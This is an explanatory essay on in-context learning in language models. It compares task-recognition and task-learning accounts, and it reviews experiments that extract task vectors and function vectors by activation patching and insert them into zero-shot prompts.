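# Task vectors and function vectors: what demonstrations encode in a language model

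## Few-shot prompts and two accounts of what they do

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A few-shot prompt gives the model some worked examples of a task, followed by an unfinished one. The prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →" contains three *demonstrations*, each an input with its output, and a *query*, the input "big", whose output the model must supply. A capable model continues with "small", even though nothing in the prompt names the task and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A *zero-shot prompt* contains only the query, "big →", which has many reasonable continuations besides "small".

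Before the model answers, its internal state has to determine which operation applies to "big". Researchers can extract part of that state as a vector from runs with demonstrations, insert it when the model processes a prompt that has none, and see the model perform the task. *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) describes one such vector, the *function vector*; a close relative is called the *task vector*. These vectors work, but what they encode is much less clear. A vector could do little more than point to an antonym routine that the model had already learned in training, or it could carry a mapping that the model worked out from the examples. The dispute began before anyone had extracted the vectors, in experiments that looked only at prompts and answers.

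### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, which first split text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token gets a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and a stack of *layers* revises that vector step by step. The vector at one token after a given layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

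In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head reads from the current token and earlier ones and adds its output to the current token's vector. The layer's other main part, the multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately, so anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer must reach the final token through attention, at one layer or another.

Two kinds of intervention show what these parts do. *Patching* writes an activation (a hidden state, or the output of a head or other component) from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the corresponding saved one. The experimenter measures how far the output moves from "Rome"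 towards "Paris", and repeats this for other activations. A shift means that the copied activation carries information that differs between the two prompts.

*Ablation* instead neutralises a component. The experimenter replaces its output with zeros or, slightly better, with its average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning inside the network, and checks what the model then does worse.

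These interventions test different things, which are easy to confuse. Copying an activation from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is enough to restore a behaviour, while spoiling an activation in a good run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, patching in one restores it, but ablating one may have little effect because the other takes over. Real networks contain such backup heads, though they usually replace only part of the ablated head's effect.

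Neither test shows that the patched activation contains the answer itself. Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, and the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied state might already contain "Paris", or it might just as well contain "Eiffel Tower" and leave the later layers to look up the city. Either would give the same patching result. Similarly, a vector for a task can be enough to trigger the task, and the model can need it, even if the mapping from inputs to outputs is somewhere else in the model.

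### Selecting a stored task, or learning a new one

On the first account, *task recognition*, the demonstrations identify a task that the model already stores in its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical version of this account. Training documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model has to infer the hidden concept behind each one to predict it well. Given a few-shot prompt, the model likewise infers the concept that the examples share. "Hot → cold" is then evidence about what kind of text this is, and the knowledge that "small" is the opposite of "big" comes from training.

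On the second account, *task learning*, the demonstrations supply a mapping that the weights do not store. Transformers can learn such a mapping from a prompt, at least in a toy setting. Atkinson and Harsha review experiments on transformers trained to solve linear regression problems in which only the examples in the prompt provide the coefficients. On noiseless data, the predictions closely match those of ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, and the experimenters could decode the fitted coefficients from the hidden states. These experiments do not establish whether a model trained on ordinary text does anything similar.

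Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two terms a form that one can test. For demonstrations with inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_K$ and labels $y_1, \ldots, y_K$, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The left side of the equation uses the input-label pairs, while the right side uses the inputs and the labels separately. Task learning depends on the pairs, but if the equation holds, it doesn't matter which label goes with which input. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are then enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if half the reviews have the wrong label.

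This definition of recognition is narrower than the general idea, because a model could use the pairing of inputs and outputs and still only be choosing among tasks it already has. For example, a model might store both "double the number" and "add three", and it would need the pair 5 → 10 to tell which one a prompt demonstrates.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in demonstrations need to be correct. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with labels picked at random from the same set, performance dropped by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, on average 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.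 When all the labels were wrong, GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain over no demonstrations in multiple choice, but its performance in classification dropped by nearly 10 points.

Other features of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, but very little when it scored the input given each label. Without the input–label format, the models scored about as poorly as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Using more than eight demonstrations improved scores little. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the input–label correspondence in the prompt, the models were not learning new tasks at test time. They saw this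 as consistent with an earlier suggestion that demonstrations serve for "task location".

That is too strong as a general claim, largely because it relies on averages that hide differences between datasets. Min and colleagues noted a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels on one financial dataset. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between correct and wholly incorrect labels. Over 17 datasets, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, but the figure ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on individual datasets. The datasets on which labels made almost no difference were also those on which the model struggled to classify anything. Wrong labels cannot lower accuracy much when the model already fails at the task, so some of the apparent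 insensitivity to labels was due to poor performance.

Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the model and the number of demonstrations for each of three kinds of label. Gold labels are the correct ones. Random labels break the pairing between inputs and labels, so they leave only recognition, as defined above. Abstract labels keep the pairing but replace words like "positive" and "negative" with symbols such as 0 and 1, and the prompt doesn't otherwise describe the task. Because even digits have associations (0 leans negative), they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets.

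With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 and OPT models, with 350 million parameters each, beat the random baseline by around 10 and 5 points respectively when given eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels and did not benefit from more demonstrations, while large models improved steeply. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label accuracy. With only 16, the biggest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their gold-label accuracy, though the biggest LLaMA model did not. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the curve was flatter for the GPT-3 models.

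This explains much of the earlier result, because most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and 16 demonstrations, where the gap between gold and random labels is small. Experiments with flipped labels, where "positive" consistently means negative, support the same conclusion. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models ignore the flip and large ones can follow it. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), flipping the labels usually hurt the performance of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly wherever they had beaten chance before the flip.

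So large models do use the pairings, but this doesn't show that they learn a new task in any deep sense. A model might recognise sentiment from the reviews themselves, which are still readable when the labels are abstract, and need the demonstrations only to find out whether 1 means positive or negative, in which case the prompt would provide a single bit of new information. Pan and colleagues concede something close to this in their limitations section, where they say the model may be mapping the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which one could call "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

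Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tried to close that loophole by scrambling the inputs. In one condition they replaced part of the vocabulary using a fixed one-to-one code, so that, for example, every "school" became "apple". In the other they chose a new random replacement at each occurrence, which leaves no code to learn. Any advantage in the first condition should therefore come from learning the code. With 20 demonstrations, the advantage ranged from −0.5 to 9.5 points across four models and four datasets, and was positive in most cases. It was no bigger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for an 8-billion-parameter one. This is decent evidence that some learning happens and that it is modest on this task.

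But this evidence still comes from outputs. A model could pass the cipher test by building a code table in one hidden state, or by looking back at the relevant demonstration each time it meets a ciphered word, and we could not tell which from its accuracy. Later work examined the network's internals, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports separate attention heads for the two abilities.

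### Ten bits or eighty-eight

The size of a single vector doesn't settle whether it encodes a pointer or a mapping, even though the vector looks small and a pointer is smaller than a mapping.

If a model stores 1,024 tasks, picking one takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of the alphabet (a → q, b → f and so on, with each letter used once as an output) takes $\log_2(26!) \approx 88$ bits, because there are 26! of them, about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

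In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) note that a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers has a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits. To measure how much of this a model can use in practice, they froze the model, put a single trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best vectors removed about 4,500 to 4,900 bits of uncertainty about the text, enough to specify some fifty permutations of the alphabet. This range includes results for texts made of random words.

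These figures show how much information an optimiser can fit into a vector, rather than how much a model writes there by itself. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, confirmed thousands of bits per vector under a stricter test of exact reproduction. But they also found that placing such a vector in a prompt lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even when the original text is still there, and almost destroys performance when the model has to generate its answer. They suspect that the vectors steer the model in a brittle way more than they provide information it can use flexibly. Even if the usable capacity is much lower than these figures, 88 bits is very little for a vector of this size, so compactness cannot decide between the accounts.

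The two accounts do differ in the alphabet example, though. If the 1,024 stored tasks were random permutations, about 39 wrong candidates would remain after the first demonstration, one or two after the second, and usually none after the third. The model could then answer for letters that no demonstration had shown. If the permutation is new, each demonstration supplies one entry of the table and almost nothing else. Ten demonstrations provide about 44 of the 88 bits needed to specify the permutation, and a query letter outside those ten still has 16 possible outputs.

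### What each account predicts about the vector

The accounts can both be partly right, for different tasks or within one task, as when a model recognises sentiment and learns which digit stands for it. In their pure forms they disagree about a vector taken from a prompt with demonstrations and patched into one without:

1. Does it work for arbitrary mappings? If the vector selects a stored task, it should fail for a fresh permutation of the alphabet, because there is nothing to select. If it carries a learned mapping, it should work, at least for the letters that the demonstrations covered. A failure here would not show that the model cannot learn the permutation, since with the demonstrations in view its attention heads can fetch the right pair directly.
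2. Does each demonstration add new content? For a selected task, further examples should only make the choice more certain, and the gain should run out once one candidate is left. For a learned permutation, every new pair should add between four and five bits in the early demonstrations, and leaving a pair out should damage the answer for that letter in particular.
3. Must the later layers already hold the mapping? A pointer is useless unless the layers after the patch contain what it points to. A vector that carries the mapping needs only layers with some general means of applying it, and changing the table in the vector should change the answers entry by entry.

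## Extracting a vector from demonstrations and patching it into a new prompt

Testing any of the three predictions requires first extracting a vector. Two groups independently published methods for this in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a single hidden state and called it a *task vector*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the outputs of a few attention heads and called the result a *function vector*. The two preprints came out on the same day, according to Todd and colleagues' project page.

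"Task vector" was already a name for the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task, but here it always means a hidden state.

### Separating the demonstrations from the query

Hendel and colleagues start from the standard view of machine learning. A learning algorithm uses a training set to choose parameters $\theta$, and a fixed rule then applies them to new inputs without using the training set again. In a linear classifier, for example, $\theta$ is a list of coefficients and the rule multiplies them with the input.

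A transformer reading a few-shot prompt doesn't have to work like this. It computes $T([S,x])$, where $S$ is the set of demonstrations and $x$ is the query, and every layer can look at both. It could find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt its output, in which case it would have no separate rule at all. The proposal is that the computation nevertheless splits in two:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S)).$$

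Here $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query.

In the prompt "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", the model makes its prediction at the final arrow, the separator between the query and the missing output. Hendel and colleagues guessed that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at this arrow and that the remaining layers use it. An ordinary run cannot confirm this, for two reasons. The arrow comes after "corn", so its hidden state may already depend on the query, and the layers after $L$ can still consult the demonstrations. The experiment removes both possibilities:

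1. Replace the real query with a dummy one, such as "plum", run the model on the demonstrations and the dummy query, and record the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This state is the task vector, and it cannot contain anything about "corn".
2. Run the model on "corn →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with the task vector.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the answer. They can still use "corn", but there are no demonstrations left to look at.

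Blocking the arrow's attention to the query, a seemingly simpler alternative to using a dummy query, performed poorly. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by testing different layers on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, whatever their size.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested task vectors on 18 tasks in seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks covered simple algorithms (the next letter of the alphabet, the first item in a list), translation, linguistic knowledge (plurals, past tenses, antonyms) and factual knowledge (the capital of a country). Every output was a single token. With the task vector in place, the models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations in the prompt. Given only a query such as "corn →", without the task vector, they reached 10 to 20%.

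*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) later tested the method on the same 18 tasks with five of the seven models and got similar results. The task vector averaged 75.8%, which falls between the 64.3% from one demonstration in the prompt and the 86.8% from five. The models averaged 12.5% with no demonstrations and 90.8% with fifteen.

Individual results vary more than the averages. On capital cities, LLaMA 13B scored 0.84 with the vector and 0.86 with the demonstrations. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case perfectly with demonstrations but scored only 0.46 with the vector, and Pythia 2.8B fell from 0.76 to 0.26 on translation from English to Spanish. LLaMA 30B output the first item in a list 96% of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector, so that task is a poor test of the vector.

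If the vector represents the task, it shouldn't depend much on which demonstrations or dummy query produced it. To check, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. In a two-dimensional plot, each task formed its own cluster, with tasks of the same category near one another. The state at the arrow therefore reliably identifies the task. But the vectors would cluster just as well if they only labeled the task as if they fully encoded its rule, so this result doesn't show whether the vector is a pointer or a mapping.

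The patched prompts contained no demonstrations, so they couldn't show whether the later layers would rely on demonstrations if there were any. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the arrow's state with the vector for a different task.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
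|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in list | First item in list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most convincing. Zero-shot accuracy at turning a bare verb into a gerund was 0.00 for every model, but with demonstrations like "go → went" in the prompt and the gerund vector in place, the model answered with forms like "going" 95% of the time. The list result is weaker evidence, because the LLaMA models pick the first item by default. On tasks like these, the state at the arrow after layer $L$ clearly affects the answer more than the demonstrations do. But overwriting that state also erases any information it held about the demonstrated task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have recovered the task from the demonstrations if the state had been blank.

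### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a very similar experiment. They averaged the final token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to the corresponding state in a zero-shot prompt, rather than overwriting it. Adding it at layer 12 of GPT-J produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a vector with a stronger effect.

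At each layer $\ell$, the hidden state at the final token is a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}.$$

The final token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the sum of its state from the layer before, the output $m_\ell$ of the multilayer perceptron, and the outputs $a_{\ell j}$ of the attention heads. Information about the demonstrations can reach the final token only through some of the $a_{\ell j}$. Most heads probably add information unrelated to the task, and the whole hidden state includes all of it. The aim was to find the heads that carry task information and use only their outputs.

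First they computed each head's average output for a task $t$:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

The set $P_t$ contains 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each. Averaging over these prompts removes much of what is specific to one query or one choice of demonstrations.

Next came a test of each head's effect. They made prompts that were no use for learning the task by shuffling the outputs among the inputs, as in "hot → short, tall → late, early → cold, big →". They ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

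$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

This is the head's *causal indirect effect*. The head's *average indirect effect* is the mean of this value over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks (18 for GPT-J). No head has a large effect alone. The strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the correct answer by about 5 percentage points on average, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B raises it by less than 4.

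The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

This $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of heads, not the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}(S)$ above. It contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The heads are the same for every task in a given model, and only their average outputs change. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the final token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model's layers, so that $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$.

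"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tests over 40 tasks and focuses on six: antonyms, capitalisation, countries' capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The accuracies below are averages over those six.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | The same, with vector | Zero-shot | The same, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
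| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 other tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector barely improved accuracy on a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

The vector raises GPT-J's accuracy by about 52 points with or without shuffled demonstrations, but the final accuracy is 33 points higher with them. Shuffled demonstrations pair inputs with the wrong outputs, but they still show what an output looks like and how the prompt is formatted, which Min and colleagues had found to matter a lot. So the function vector doesn't replace everything that demonstrations provide, even on these simple tasks.

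Selecting heads clearly beat adding the average of the whole hidden state, which took GPT-J to only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. But function vectors did worse than task vectors on Hendel's 18 tasks, where Ding and colleagues measured 48.2% for function vectors and 75.8% for task vectors. This is probably because a task vector replaces the final token's state, while a function vector is added to it, and what is already there can interfere. The choice of layer may also matter, since Hendel's method searches for the best one.

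### Moving the vector into ordinary sentences

A vector extracted from prompts in one format can also work in others. Todd and colleagues extracted theirs from prompts that mark inputs with "Q:" and outputs with "A:", then tested them in 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …". The vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% without demonstrations and from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled demonstrations, though results varied a lot between templates.

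They also tested the vectors in sentences that don't resemble a list of examples. They put a query word into a sentence such as 'The word "x", means', added the vector at the last token and at every token the model then generated, and checked whether the correct output appeared among the first five new tokens. The antonym vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on this sentence from 1.5% to 55.2%. The French translation vector raised it from 0.0% to 51.2%, and the plural vector from 0.0% to 82.9%. With the sentence "When I think of x, I usually", the correct antonym appeared 61.1% of the time, but the correct French translation appeared only 19.0% of the time and the correct past tense only 16.1%.

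The effect is strong enough to produce some odd continuations. With the antonym vector, GPT-J generated the claims that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct" and that the dictionary meaning of "marriage" is "divorce". With the capital-city vector, a sentence about a visit to Mongolia turned into one about Ulaanbaatar.

The French vector sometimes made the model carry on in French after it had translated the word. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector had captured more than the single-word task in the demonstrations. That may well be true, but they also added the vector again at every new token, which would push each next word towards French anyway.

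They also suggest that models use a similar representation when they predict ordinary text. The results are consistent with this idea but don't quite establish it. The later layers respond to the vector in the middle of ordinary prose, but one would have to record the heads' outputs there to find out whether the model ever produces such a vector itself.

### A parameter or a reference

The two groups describe their vectors differently. Hendel and colleagues treat the vector as the parameter of a function. They write that it "essentially represents the mapping/rule" in the demonstrations, and that in-context learning compresses the demonstrations into it. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure but not carrying it out. They compare it to a function reference in a programming language, which a program can use to call a function but which doesn't contain the function's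 code.

The equation $T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$ is compatible with both task learning and task recognition. If $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is a number between 1 and 1,024 and $f$ runs the stored routine with that number, the equation holds exactly, and the vector only identifies the routine. The equation also holds if $\mathcal{A}(S)$ lists all 26 entries of a permutation of the alphabet and $f$ looks up the query in that list, in which case the vector contains the whole mapping. The equation only excludes models whose later layers use the demonstrations directly. Hendel and colleagues showed that the computation can be split this way, to a good approximation, on their tasks, but how much of the rule is in the vector and how much is in $f$ is still open.

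Todd and colleagues support their reading partly with an argument about antonyms. Suppose the vector worked by simple addition, so that adding $v$ to the representation of "big" gave that of "small". Since the opposite of "small" is "big", adding $v$ again would have to lead back:

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero and the two words would have the same representation. A fixed vector that produces antonyms in both directions must therefore trigger further, nonlinear computation. The effect also falls to almost nothing when the vector is added in the late layers, which again suggests that it depends on computation in the layers between the insertion point and the output.

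I think this argument is sound, but it only shows that the vector isn't the finished operation. That would also be true if the vector were a parameter, like the coefficients of a linear classifier, which do nothing until they are multiplied by an input. To show that the vector is a reference, one must show that the later layers already contain the particular mapping.

### The limits of familiar tasks

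That stronger claim is almost certainly true for antonyms and translation, because a few French words with their English translations do not determine the English for another French word. If a task vector from those demonstrations leads the model to translate a new word correctly, the translation must have come from the weights. The same is true of capitals, past tenses of irregular verbs and the religions of historical figures, which make up a large part of both task lists.

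So task recognition predicts the high scores on these tasks, but the scores are not evidence against task learning, because even a model that could write a new mapping into the vector would not have needed to do so here.

Both groups also worked mostly with tasks that the models did well. With demonstrations in the prompt, LLaMA 13B scored above 0.7 on 17 of Hendel's 18 tasks. Todd and colleagues analysed a task only if the model, given ten demonstrations, beat the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. They dropped tasks such as picking the alphabetically first word from a list, on which GPT-J did no better than chance. For the accuracies in the table above, they also kept only the queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the figures measure what share of the model's existing ability the vector restores. Removing this last filter lowered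 GPT-J's accuracy only slightly on a few tasks.

Filtering for tasks the model does well is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, since a model that can't do a task has no mechanism for it. But a model might also do well on an unfamiliar task, such as a new permutation of the alphabet, by looking up the right pair in the prompt. Such a task would easily pass the filter, though neither task list includes one.

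"Previous letter", which maps "b" to "a", is the closest thing to a hard case. It has the same form as "next letter" and about as many entries, but text that runs through the alphabet backwards is surely much rarer. The three LLaMA models did slightly better on "next letter" with the vector than with the demonstrations. On "previous letter", all seven models did worse with the vector, with accuracies of only 0.22 to 0.56, against 0.30 to 0.80 with demonstrations. The models had trouble with this task even when given demonstrations, and the vector preserved about 73% of their few-shot accuracy over all seven together, not very far below the usual 80 to 90%.

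The experiments also provide little evidence about whether inserting a vector once could keep a model on task throughout a long answer. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers and named this as a limitation. Todd and colleagues allowed longer answers but scored only the first token, except in the tests with ordinary sentences, where they added the vector again at every step.

Finally, patching in a vector shows only that the vector, together with the query and the model's later layers, is enough to make the model perform the task. Neither accuracy test removed the vector from a normal few-shot run to see how much accuracy would drop. The experiment with conflicting tasks comes closest, but it replaces one task's state with another's instead of removing it.

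### Fitting a vector to the answers

Extracted vectors do much less well on text classification. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compared several methods on eight classification datasets. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.48% with no demonstrations and 82.66% with thirty. The task vector reached 70.75%, about 38% of the gain from demonstrations, and the function vector reached 66.75%, about 17%. In Ding's test on the 18 word tasks, the task vector recovered about 81% of the gain. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a vector can't raise the score by making the model answer in the right form, which could be a good part of its effect on the word tasks.

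They argue that accuracy alone gives little insight into why one method beats another or how to design a better one. They therefore compare the predicted probabilities as well:

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{demonstrations}} \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}})\big].$$

This metric is the average divergence between the model's predictions with demonstrations and its predictions with the vector. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Methods with a smaller divergence tended to be more accurate.

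Their own method is meant to make it small. They run the model on 256 unlabelled queries, with and without demonstrations, and fit a matrix $W$ that predicts from the zero-shot state how the demonstrations will change it. For a new query with final hidden state $h$, they add $Wh$. This raises the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 75.46%. $Wh$ is a better stand-in for demonstrations, but hardly a task vector in the original sense, because it differs for every query and is added after the last layer, when the state only has to be converted into probabilities. A good fit at that point imitates the model's answers without showing where, or whether, the model represents the task.

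Other methods fit directly to correct answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined extraction with fitting in *Implicit In-Context Learning*. They ran the model on each demonstration separately and averaged the outputs of its attention and multilayer perceptron components at the last token. They then mixed these averages into the model's activations for the query, using four coefficients per layer. They trained only these coefficients, 128 in total for the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Accuracy over nine classification datasets was 75.12%, compared with 76.37% with demonstrations in the prompt and 66.16% for a task vector.

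The method depends on both the averages and the 128 trained coefficients. Accuracy fell to 34.61% when Li and colleagues replaced the averages with random noise. Kwon and colleagues ran the method with default coefficients instead of trained ones, on a larger Llama 2 model and a similar group of datasets, and it scored 60.37%, barely above the zero-shot score of 59.15%.

Ding and colleagues train their vectors without using any activations from demonstrations. They start with two vectors of zeros and adjust them until the model gives the right answers to as many as 256 training queries per task. They add the vectors at the bottom of the model rather than at a middle layer, one at the tokens where the model produces the answer and the other at the rest of the query. On Hendel's 18 tasks this gives 91.5%, slightly more than with fifteen demonstrations. They also describe a method closer to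 the original, from Yang and colleagues' *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), which trains a single vector on the answers at a chosen layer and token.

It is tempting to treat these as improved versions of the same object, so that the trained vector is what the demonstrations were trying to write and the extracted one is a poor copy. I don't think that's right. An extracted vector is the result of a computation that the model performs when it reads demonstrations:

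$$\theta_{\text{extracted}} = \mathcal{A}(S).$$

A trained vector is the result of a search over all the vectors that the experimenter could insert:

$$\theta_{\text{trained}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \text{loss}\big(f(x_i; \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The search uses only the later layers $f$ and the correct answers, not the computation $\mathcal{A}$ that turns demonstrations into a vector, so it can find vectors that no prompt would produce. The vectors in which Kuratov and colleagues stored large amounts of text are an extreme case.

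Fitted vectors can produce higher accuracy than demonstrations do. One of Li and colleagues' datasets asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Llama 2 7B scored 52.56% with demonstrations, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 73.84% with the method's trained coefficients. Kwon and colleagues found an even clearer case on the same dataset when they fitted their additions on a model with 72 billion parameters and transferred them to one with 7 billion. The smaller model scored 90.24% with the transferred additions, compared with 76.00% with demonstrations in its own prompt. Because the improvement came from the larger model, it isn't evidence of what the smaller model had itself encoded from demonstrations.

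Trained vectors are still useful evidence about the later layers. If training finds a vector that makes a model apply a fresh permutation of the alphabet, those layers can read an arbitrary table from a vector, and the next question is whether demonstrations ever produce such a vector. Ding and colleagues' results don't show that the layers can do this, because their tasks are as familiar as Hendel's, and they conclude that their vectors mainly bring out answers the model already holds. But if a thorough search finds no vector at a given layer and token that makes the model apply the permutation, no set of demonstrations can produce a working one there.

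## How separate demonstrations combine into one vector

A prompt yields one function vector whether it contains three demonstrations or ten. Knowing how the model combines the demonstrations would help determine whether each one adds its own input-output pair to the vector or only more evidence of the same task.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information moves through the prompt in Gemma-2 2B. They chose five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, and naming a country's capital or an athlete's sport. They cut the connection from one word to a later one by replacing what the later word's attention heads read from the earlier word with activations from a prompt of random words that had the same separators. They cut each connection in every layer and head at once, and looked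 for a small set of connections that, left intact, was enough for nearly normal accuracy.

In the simplest candidate mechanism, the model processes each demonstration separately. Each output token takes information from its own input, and the final separator token takes information from all the outputs and the query. Task information therefore builds up at the output tokens before it reaches the final separator. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

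| Task | Whole model | Demonstrations kept apart | With links between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

Keeping the demonstrations separate is nearly enough for copying and the past tense, but not for capitalisation or capital cities. Those two tasks benefit from links that run from earlier outputs to later outputs and from each input to the next. These links mostly act in the lower half of the layers, while the final token collects most of its information in the middle and upper layers. The model therefore first adjusts each demonstration using earlier ones and then combines them. Function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues identify by patching, mostly belong to the second stage.

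Larger models also need these links between demonstrations, though not always for the same tasks. With the demonstrations kept apart, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 80% on capital cities, close to its normal 89%, but only 34% on capitalisation.

### What the final token collects

Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the activations that the final token read from the outputs. When the replacements came from another prompt for the same task, with "Panama → Panama City" in place of "Georgia → Tbilisi", accuracy did not drop, so the later layers used nothing specific to the original words. When the replacements came from mismatched pairs such as "France → London", performance broke down on four of the five tasks, so the model does use the relation between input and output.

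The exception was the athlete task, on which the model kept over 90% of its accuracy even when the demonstrations paired athletes with the wrong sports. It was enough that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. This plausibly explains some of the insensitivity to wrong labels that Min and colleagues found.

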